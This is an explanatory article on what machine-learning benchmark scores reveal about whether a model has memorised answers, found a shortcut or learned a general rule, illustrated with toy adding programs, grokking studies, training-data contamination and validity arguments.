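# What a benchmark score shows about what a model has learned

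## Test sets, scores and four ways to pass the same test

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments read them as evidence of what it can do. A score measures how many answers are right, but not how the model reached them, so the same score can come from stored answers, a shortcut or a general rule. Stored answers are responses memorised for particular questions rather than worked out by a rule. A shortcut is a cue or partial rule that gives right answers on the test's data but not on the task in general. A general rule is a procedure that gives right answers across the whole task, including cases unlike those in training.

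### Training data and test data

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, its parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output. Training starts from roughly random parameters. The training software feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the errors on the examples are usually small. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up following, and many different rules fit any set of examples.

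For this reason researchers split the data at random into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they use only afterwards to test it. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Overfitting means fitting features of the training data that do not hold for new cases, and a model that overfits does well on the training set and badly on the test set. The test set must play no part in training. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a chapter of an online textbook, extends this rule to the choice of the model's settings, since someone who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test set for training.

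In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test sets, a metric and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to identify the digit in each image, the metric is the share of test images for which a model does so correctly, and a leaderboard ranks the entries. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

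### What a score estimates

The average error on the test items is the empirical error. For a model f and n test items, each with a question xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, it is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, and ℓ is the penalty for that answer. In the simplest case the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical error is then the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is 1 minus that share. A model that answers 81 of 1,620 questions wrong has an empirical error of 0.05 and an accuracy of 95%.

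Usually the reader of a score cares about questions beyond those on the test. The expected error is the average over the whole population they came from:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X is a random question from the population, Y is its right answer, and E stands for the average over all such draws. This formula gives the error rate a tester would find with an endless supply of new questions of the same kind. For most tasks nobody can compute it, so the empirical error serves as an estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to be sound: the test items must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from the same population, and there must be enough of them. Neither formula depends on how f finds its answers.

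### Four adding programs

A simple example is the addition of two whole numbers from 10 to 99. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs, counting 27 + 35 and 35 + 27 separately. A random 80% of them, 6,480 pairs, form the training set, and the other 1,620 form the test set. Four programs take the test, and an answer is right only if every digit is right.

The lookup table holds the 6,480 training pairs with their sums and returns 0 for everything else. It scores 100% on the training pairs and 0% on the held-out pairs. A lecture from the University of Würzburg uses the same construction as its standard example of overfitting. Over all 8,100 pairs the table scores 80%, so its expected error is 0.20 if the population includes the training pairs and 1 if it does not. In most real tasks, including the training data in the population hardly matters, because the population is so large that a new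 question almost never repeats an old one. Here it changes the result greatly, and generalisation concerns only the pairs outside the training set.

A random split doesn't guarantee that the held-out questions are really new. Suppose that, when 27 + 35 is missing from the table, the program looks up 35 + 27 instead. It would then get about 79% of the held-out pairs right, although it still cannot add.

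The carry-dropper adds the units and the tens but leaves out the 1 carried from the units column. It gets 42 + 35 right. For 27 + 35, it adds 7 and 5, writes the 2 of 12, adds 2 and 3, and returns 52 instead of 62. Of the 100 possible combinations of two units digits, 55 add up to 9 or less and produce no carry. The program is therefore right on 55% of all pairs, 4,455 out of 8,100, and on about the same share of the held-out pairs. If no sum in the test has a carry from the units column, the program scores 100%, and the test cannot show that its partial rule is a shortcut.

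The score also depends on the scoring rule. If each correct digit earned partial credit, the carry-dropper's average over all 8,100 pairs would rise from 55% to 81%, with no change in the program.

The two-column adder carries correctly. For 57 + 58, it writes 5, carries 1, gets 11 in the tens column and returns 115. But it reads only the last two digits of each number, while the full adder works through every column. Both score 100% on the training pairs and the held-out pairs, and even a test of all 8,100 two-digit pairs would not distinguish them. Their answers differ on longer numbers. For 345 + 278, the two-column adder reads 45 and 78 and returns 123, while the full adder returns 623. The two-column adder can never return more than 198, and two three-digit numbers add up to at least 200, so it is wrong on all 810,000 three-digit pairs.

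| Program | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | Held-out pairs without a carry from the units | Three-digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carry-dropper | about 55% | about 55% | 100% | 55% |
| Two-column adder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Full adder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the carry-dropper also adds the hundreds and drops only the carry from the units. On that assumption, it does much worse than the two-column adder on two-digit numbers but better on three-digit ones. So the ranking can reverse when the scores change, but it doesn't have to. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the order of well-known image-recognition models stayed largely the same from one dataset to the next, even where their accuracies changed.

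*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules in much the same way. Some rules fit only the training data, some also pass a test on similar data, and some of those still work when the data change in a systematic way. In one demonstration, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned these positions. New pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal this, because the network did well on them, but when the shapes moved it could only guess.

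By that standard, the two-column adder uses a shortcut if the task is addition in general. If the task is only to add numbers from 10 to 99, its procedure covers the whole task and counts as a general rule. We therefore have to specify which ability the score is supposed to measure before we can call a procedure a shortcut.

### Do real networks behave like this?

The carry-dropper's method appears in *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014). Zaremba and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one character at a time, to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. That figure is generous, since the network received the correct earlier digits of the answer before it predicted each next one. They then listed ways to score well without the proper procedure, including adding digit by digit while ignoring the carries, and memorising all sums of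 two-digit numbers, then cutting longer sums into such pieces. They wrote that they did not know how heavily their network relied on memorisation, and that a large difference between training and test data could settle it.

Ten years later Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, ran an experiment of that kind. They took GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Trained on a random 70% of the pairs, it scored 100% on the rest. Then they removed a square block of 441 neighbouring pairs, centred on 50 + 50, from the addition table and trained on everything else, more than 95% of the data. The model answered correctly near the edges of the block and failed towards the middle. When the block was about 10 numbers wide, the failures disappeared.

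That result fits none of the four programs. The model did far better than a lookup table on a random split, but it seems to have worked out each new sum from close neighbours in the training data. A random split leaves every test question with plenty of these neighbours, so a model could get a perfect held-out score by doing something quite close to recalling stored answers. Two larger models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, showed similar gaps. All of these models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence about random splits than about how current systems add.

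Networks don't always end up this way. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work in which a transformer (the design behind today's language models) with only two layers learned the ordinary carrying procedure. It also cites larger models that were good at standard addition but did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. Training on the same task can evidently lead to either outcome.

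### What is different for large language models

We know which 6,480 pairs the four programs were trained on. A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Most of that text comes from the internet, where benchmarks are also published. Hardt points out that a tester can neither know nor control what such a model was trained on before the test, so someone reading its score can't tell which test questions were in the training data. This matters because a model can score very differently on the two kinds of question, as the lookup table did when it scored 100% on training pairs and 0% on held-out pairs.

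Developers disclose little about their training data or how far it overlaps with test data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. Five points concerned the training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description would let someone rebuild it. Eight companies earned none of the five. Twelve companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but none adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test data.

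On 2 August 2026 the European Union began to enforce a duty on providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. By early December the AI Accountability Lab, which runs the public tracker *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models for which it could not find one. It gave the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F. In August the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) noted that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used, and that none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. The lab is mainly concerned about copyright holders, but the same gaps stop anyone from checking whether a given test question was in the training data.

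The other difference is in what researchers claim. One language model takes on almost any task that a user can put into words, and Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that researchers now use benchmarks to credit such models with broad capabilities, such as legal reasoning. An expected error is defined over a population of questions. For two-digit addition, that population is a list of 8,100 pairs. Nobody has a comparable list for legal reasoning, so it is much less clear what a score on a few hundred legal questions estimates.

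### Before the next test

Suppose an unknown program scores 100% on the 1,620 held-out pairs. Which test would tell the possible programs apart, and what can a reader conclude before anyone runs that test?

If the split is sound, the program is neither the lookup table nor the carry-dropper, and it will very probably do well on other two-digit pairs from the same random draw. The score doesn't support any claim about three-digit numbers, because the two-column adder and the full adder would both get it. The question 345 + 278 separates those two. A right answer still does not prove that the program is a full adder, since a three-column adder would also pass, and any finite test leaves out some longer sum. If nobody can confirm that the split is sound, as is usual with a large language model, the program might also be the lookup table.

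## What decides whether training ends in stored answers or a general rule

The lookup table and the full adder both score 100% on their training pairs. Training only reduces the errors on those pairs, so it is not obvious why it should ever produce the adder. A 2016 experiment showed that neural networks can generalise even when they are large enough to memorise their training data, which ruled out the usual explanation until then, that a model generalises because it is too small to memorise.

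### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They first used the true labels, then gave every photograph a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can get such labels right only by storing them.

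One network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% on the training photographs with both true and random labels. On the test photographs, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is about what guessing among ten classes gives. Random labels hardly slowed the training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

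The network had room to store all 50,000 true labels as well, but it learned something that worked on new photographs. Only the labels differed between the two runs. The network's size, design and training procedure were the same, and so was its training score.

Classical learning theory guarantees that if a learner can produce only a narrow enough range of functions, a function that does well on the training data will probably do about as well on new data. The guarantee doesn't cover a network that can fit any labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theory isn't refuted when such a network generalises well, since a learner can do so without a guarantee. But the theory doesn't explain why the network generalises well.

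Zhang and colleagues also tested regularisation, which is anything in training that favours simpler or smaller solutions. One common form is weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters, or weights, a little at every step. Another is training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures. With both, the same network scored 89.05% on the test photographs, about three points more than with neither. So regularisation helped, but most of the generalisation happened without it.

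### A bound from the length of a description

Another approach is to ignore the size of the network and ask how many bits it takes to describe the function it has learned. Suppose the description takes L bits, in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data, and that the n training examples are independent draws from one population. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

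R(f) is the expected error, as before, and R̂(f) is now the error on the training data. The square root is the largest gap between them that the theorem allows.

The proof starts with a single function, chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error on n random examples is more than ε below its expected error is at most e^(−2nε²). Training searches through many functions, and one of them may look good by luck, so we have to add up the chances for all of them. We allow each function a share δ × 2^(−L) of the total failure probability δ, where L is the length of the function's description. If no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the square root.

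Here are some values for CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05:

| What the description contains | L in bits | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A short rule | 1,000 | 8 |
| A long rule | 100,000 | 83 |
| 50,000 random labels, one of ten classes each | 166,000 | 107 |
| 1.65 million parameters at 32 bits each | 53 million | 1,900 |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bounds in the last two rows guarantee nothing. Researchers call such bounds vacuous. That is the right result for random labels, because no code can shorten most random lists, and the network that stored one did fail on new photographs. For the network trained on true labels, the bound in the last row is vacuous only because writing out every parameter is a wasteful way to describe the network.

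Stored answers also need more bits as the data grow. Each new entry in the table of two-digit sums is one of 179 possible answers and adds about 7.5 bits, so L rises in proportion to n and the gap never shrinks. The full adder is a rule that takes the same number of bits however many sums are in the data, so its gap falls towards zero as n grows.

Getting a useful bound for a real network requires finding a short description of it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that did this for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10. With at least 95% probability, the network's expected error was no more than 16.6%. Such results are usually called PAC-Bayes bounds, and in their general form they cover a range of similar functions instead of a single one. If many nearby parameter settings work equally well, the description can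 be shorter because it doesn't have to specify one exactly.

A model with a short description and a low training error will generalise, but a long description does not show that a model will fail. For held-out questions, the formula does not include the description length L, because the model was fixed before the tester drew the questions. Only the sampling error of the test remains.

### No free lunch, and the preference for simple solutions

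Training data alone never determine how a learner should answer examples it hasn't seen. Each of the 1,620 held-out sums has 179 possible answers, from 20 to 198. If every way of assigning those answers were equally likely, the training pairs would carry no information about the held-out sums, and any program, including the full adder, would get 1 in 179 right on average. Mathematicians have proved several such results, known as no-free-lunch theorems, which show that every learning method does badly on some tasks.

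A learner can therefore succeed only through its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends to choose when the data allow several. This bias comes partly from the network's design. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain network that lacked the structure that suits the 1.65-million-parameter network to pictures. Without regularisation, both networks fitted the true training labels perfectly, but the plain one scored only 52.39% on the test photographs, against 85.75% for the other.

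The training procedure can also favor some solutions over others, even when nobody intends it. Suppose a model has two weights, and the data require only that they add up to 2. The weights 1 and 1 satisfy this, and so do 101 and −99. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, because each contributes equally to the error. It stops at 1 and 1, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual training method favors such solutions in every linear model, and suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks.

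Wilson argues that a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions is enough to reproduce what Zhang and colleagues saw. His examples include a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. If the data points lie on a line, the polynomial stays close to that line, because the higher powers are penalised more heavily and are not needed. If the points are pure noise, it bends to pass through every point. A well-understood model can therefore memorise noise and still generalise on orderly data.

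The same idea explains double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error first falls, then rises, and then falls again, often below the earlier minimum. The error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit every training example. At that size, hardly any of the functions the model can represent fit the data, and those that do must bend to match its every accidental feature. In a larger model, many functions fit perfectly, and training tends to end in a smooth one. Belkin and colleagues made the pattern widely known in 2019, though Wilson traces it back to 1989 and shows it in simple linear models. A large number of parameters is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorised its training data.

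Wilson concludes that long-established theory already explains why neural networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree. How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to generalisation without some further assumption. The description-length bound holds for any code fixed in advance, but it is useful only if the functions that fit the data are short in that code, which depends on the data and can't be established by mathematics alone.

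That seems right, and Wilson's own argument relies on such a fact. He cites a study by Goldblum and colleagues, which found that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards simple patterns. This finding is empirical and may not hold everywhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, who argue that the usual bias of neural networks suits images but not tables of numbers. So a network design that generalises well on one kind of data may not do so on another.

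### A network that memorises first and generalises later

Sometimes a network stores answers first and learns a general rule later in the same training run, a pattern researchers call grokking. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic often got every training example right early on but began to generalise only much later.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues analyzed the inner workings of such a network. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is one full turn plus 37. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through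 the training pairs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

By then the network was using a procedure that nobody had programmed:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these with the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching formula for sines, to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
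3. For each candidate answer c from 0 to 112, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the results for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The fourth step is necessary because a single frequency separates the candidate answers poorly. For 100 + 50, the right answer, 37, scores 1 at frequency 14, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from all five frequencies with equal weight gives 5 for 37 and about 1.4 for 45.

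Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this procedure by deleting frequencies from its output. Its performance fell to chance when they deleted the five frequencies and improved slightly when they deleted the others instead.

They then traced how the procedure developed during training. Until about pass 1,400, the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually developed the trigonometric procedure, although its errors on the test pairs hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, once weight decay had removed the stored answers. For about 8,000 passes, the network was therefore developing a general rule that did not show in its training or test score.

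Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks only memorised their training examples, and with enough training data they learned the rule without any delay.

### Why the rule wins, and when it doesn't

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain these observations as a competition inside the network. They call a mechanism that turns inputs into answers a circuit, and suppose that the network can contain two kinds, one that memorises and one that generalises. Training with weight decay minimises the sum

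error on the training data + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. In these networks the error term measures confidence as well as correctness. Once every training answer is right, the network can still reduce it by making its right answers more confident, which takes larger weights, while the second term pulls the weights down. The circuit that gets more confidence out of the same amount of weight therefore grows at the expense of the other.

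The amount of data determines which circuit needs less weight. A memorising circuit has to store something for every new example, so its weight grows with the dataset, while a generalising circuit already gives the right answer to new examples and needs no more weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule needs 20 units of weight and memorising needs 0.02 units per example. Memorising then needs less weight up to 1,000 examples, and the rule needs less beyond that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. Grokking occurs above it if the network also learns to memorise faster than it learns the rule.

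To test the theory on the same clock arithmetic, they first measured separately how much weight memorising and generalising required. They used networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, and networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric procedure. To reach the same confidence, the memorising networks needed more weight as the dataset grew, while the generalising ones did not.

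Varma and colleagues also made a second, new prediction, that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small part of its data, below the critical size. They call this ungrokking. When they reduced the remaining dataset, the final test accuracy dropped sharply from very high to almost zero. The drop came at the same size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts, because that strength does not affect which circuit is more efficient. They found the same pattern on other tasks. At least in small networks like these, fine-tuning on a small dataset can replace a rule with stored answers, so a score from before the fine-tuning may not hold afterwards.

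Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues ran 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, which they named semi-grokking. One settled at a test accuracy of 83%. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows a mixture without requiring one, and they suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more time. But it shows that an intermediate score can come from a network that holds both a general rule and stored answers.

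Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Other researchers have seen grokking without it, though it took longer, and Zhang and colleagues' image networks generalised quite well with no explicit regularisation. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has a similar effect by itself, as it did in the example with two weights.

### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small language models on random text, which has no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which comes to 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. They increased the number of sequences until the amount stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Across the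 models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the precision raised the limit only slightly.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ordinary web text. When the dataset fit within the models' capacity, the models stored details of individual passages. Test performance got worse as the dataset approached that capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it, another case of double descent. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left for individual passages can reduce its errors further only by using patterns that many passages share.

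Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it can have stored only a tiny part of its training text. This limit is no reason to think that the model hasn't stored a particular benchmark, because benchmarks are tiny too. The answers to 1,000 questions with four options each take 2,000 bits, which would fill about 560 parameters, not counting whatever the model needs to recognise the questions. Morris and colleagues also removed duplicate passages from their data, whereas a popular benchmark may appear on many web pages.

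They also found that completing a passage correctly does not prove that a model stored it. With enough training data, their models completed passages from the training set hardly more often than unseen passages.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model can generalise before it runs out of capacity to memorise. In one, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number. Some small models generalised at once, even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. Song and Ye think the outcome depends on whether a model is faster at learning the rule or at memorising the examples. For each size, they measured how long a model took to learn division and how long it took to fit the same amount of random labels. Larger models did both faster, but their memorising sped up more. Grokking appeared at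 about the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule.

Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes were in almost the same order, though the predictions were typically 48% too high. From the trend, Song and Ye also predicted that no model of any size would consistently grok on primes above about 168. This prediction failed at 173, 181 and 191 but held at 197 and 199. The race idea therefore gets the general pattern right, but the exact numbers must be refitted for each set-up.

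In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), three very small language models learned an artificial language with six symbols. Early in training, long before they could have run out of capacity, they improved equally on strings they had seen and on new ones. With further training, up to a million steps, the two larger models became more specialized in the strings they had seen and got worse at new ones. This is the reverse of grokking, so longer training can't be relied on to replace stored answers with a rule.

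### Does any of this apply to large language models?

These networks are tiny, and modular arithmetic has a short, exact rule while most of language does not, so the findings may not carry over to large language models. Varma and colleagues accept part of this objection. Predicting text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the many circuits involved to differ widely in efficiency and in how fast a network learns them. A sudden jump requires two clearly separate groups of circuits with nothing in between. Large language models also see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they may never memorise everything and then keep training.

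Some direct evidence from language models trained on ordinary text comes from description-length bounds. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds for these models that guaranteed anything, but they required such heavy compression that the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters by counting each token, rather than each document, as a data point.

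In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found much shorter descriptions of trained models. They train a student model on text it generates itself, while a teacher model trained on real text picks which samples to use. Anyone with the list of picks can repeat the training and rebuild the student, so the list fully describes it. The list is short because recording a pick takes bits only where the teacher and student disagree.

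For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the description came to about 1 bit per parameter, or a twentieth of a bit per training token, which is far too little to reproduce the text. Larger models needed fewer bits than small ones to reach the same performance. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then steadily worsened, a sign that the model was gradually memorising.

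Strictly speaking, these bounds apply to the student, not the teacher. They also concern how well a model predicts the next token in text from the same source, which is very different from accuracy on legal or mathematical questions.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) followed the internal representations of models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters during their main training. In the two larger models, the representations first gained information about the text and later lost much of it, keeping mainly what helped predict the next token. The smallest model did not complete the second stage, and its representations fluctuated and slowly moved away from the best possible compression.

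The objection is right about the sudden jump, and none of these results depends on one. The trade-off still seems to apply to large models, which store far less than their training text contains and memorise more when data are repeated. But all of these measurements are averages over huge amounts of text. A model could have learned a general rule for addition and still have stored the answers to a particular law exam, and the averages would not show it.

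### A low error does not identify the rule

Even in modular addition, a perfect score doesn't show which procedure a network uses. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues found some networks using the trigonometric procedure described above, which they called the Clock, and others using a different one, which they called the Pizza. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), a single network can run several procedures in parallel. The difference doesn't matter to the user here, because there are only 12,769 questions and every procedure answers them all correctly.

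A preference for simple solutions works against stored answers, but it can favour a shortcut when two procedures agree on the training distribution (the population of cases from which the training data come) and disagree elsewhere. Suppose that none of the training sums has a carry from the units column. The carry-dropper is then always right, and it has one fewer step than the full adder. A preference for short descriptions or small weights would favour the carry-dropper, and differences in learning speed probably would too. The bound would also hold for the carry-dropper, since its error on new sums without a carry is zero.

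Training data prevents this if it includes enough examples on which the shortcut fails. In the full set of two-digit sums, 45% have a carry from the units, so a program that drops carries would make too many errors for training to retain it. If only one sum in a thousand had a carry, a training set of 5,000 would contain about five. The argument about critical dataset size suggests that it might then be more efficient to drop carries and store those five answers separately than to learn how to carry. The resulting program would score 100% on the training data and about 99.9% on a random held-out set.

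## Saying exactly what a score is meant to show

If a program that drops carries and stores a few exceptions scores 99.9%, the score supports the claim that it will do well on more sums from the same source, but not the claim that it can add. The first step in judging a result is therefore to write down the claim precisely enough that evidence could count against it. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from the Stanford institute HAI, recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

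### From a score to an ability

Headlines usually go straight from a score to an ability. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The score is a good estimate of the model's accuracy on some population of questions.
2. That population represents the task.
3. Success on the task requires the ability.
4. Nothing else explains this model's success.

The estimate is wrong if the test questions were in the training data, as the lookup table shows. A very short test can also mislead. The carry-dropper is right on 55% of pairs, so it will answer all three questions correctly on a three-question test about one time in six. A confidence interval would show how uncertain such a score is.

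Even a perfect estimate of a model's accuracy may be for the wrong population of problems. An addition test can't reveal that a model drops carries if no problem requires one, or that it adds only two columns if every number has two digits. A larger test of the same kind would only confirm the result.

Now suppose the claimed ability is mathematical reasoning. The full adder gets every sum right at any length, but it only follows a fixed procedure and can't tell whether a word problem calls for addition or subtraction. Addition doesn't require mathematical reasoning, so no set of addition questions, however varied, can support the claim.

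The last premise is false when a model succeeds by a method that the test's makers overlooked. Suppose a multiple-choice test offers 52, 62, 63 and 72 as options for 27 + 35. The wrong options are small changes to the right one, as they often are in real tests, so the right answer, 62, is the only option that shares a digit with each of the others. A program that picks the option with the most digits in common with the rest will get this question right without being given the numbers to add.

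Real benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. On MMLU, which has four options per question, it got 39% right, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it got 41%, against 10% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the right answer easier to spot.

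These figures show that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees the question may not use it. Without fine-tuning, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Some ways of answering without the question also take knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling.

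Testers can rule out this explanation by removing the options. Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers and had a second model compare each one with the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the second model's judgments agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the written answers. Multiple-choice results agreed poorly with that check, mostly because models picked the right options for problems they could not solve without seeing the options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps automatic scoring, in which testers pool the options of several questions into one list and delete some of the right answers, so that "none" is sometimes correct.

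### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", which means that the same score can support one conclusion but not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI.

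This is the argument-based account of validity, which is associated with the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. A rival account treats validity as a property of the test itself, which is valid if, for example, the ability causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka prefer the argument-based account because they want to know what people may conclude from benchmarks. They write the argument as

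M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the inference. The scores and assumptions together must guarantee the inference, so any gap in the argument has to appear as an assumption that someone can check. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the inference, including the ability and the range of cases it covers.
2. List the conditions that must hold for the scores to support it.
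3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

The conditions fall into several kinds. The table gives the main ones, with criterion validity taken from Salaudeen and colleagues:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example for an adding program |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The score is a sound estimate of the expected error | The held-out pairs were absent from training |
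| Content | The questions and scoring rule cover the named task | The test includes carries and long numbers |
| External | The result holds on other datasets, related problems and scoring rules | The program does as well on another tester's sums |
| Criterion | The score predicts or agrees with a separately measured outcome | Higher scores go with fewer mistakes in a shop's accounts |

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the other kinds of validity as parts of it. Salaudeen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for claims about things that nobody can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is one example, whereas a tester can measure accuracy on the exercises in a particular algebra textbook by setting those exercises. A claim about mathematical reasoning therefore needs indirect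 support. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of reasoning (convergent validity) and be largely unrelated to scores on tests of different abilities, such as memorisation (discriminant validity).

### What ImageNet scores support

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the four steps to the ImageNet Challenge, an annual contest in classifying photographs. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. They examine the inference that error rates on ImageNet reflect error rates on image classification in general.

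Internal validity is doubtful because researchers tested models on the same images for years and adapted them to earlier results. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new images by the original method and found that models did about 11–14% worse on them, though the ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which would not be expected if reuse of the old images had caused it. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were collected.

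Studies that tested external validity with other image collections also found much lower scores, with the models ranked in nearly the same order. Even slight damage to the pictures could reduce accuracy sharply. When experts allowed several correct labels per picture, the ranking held but the improvements from one model to the next looked smaller.

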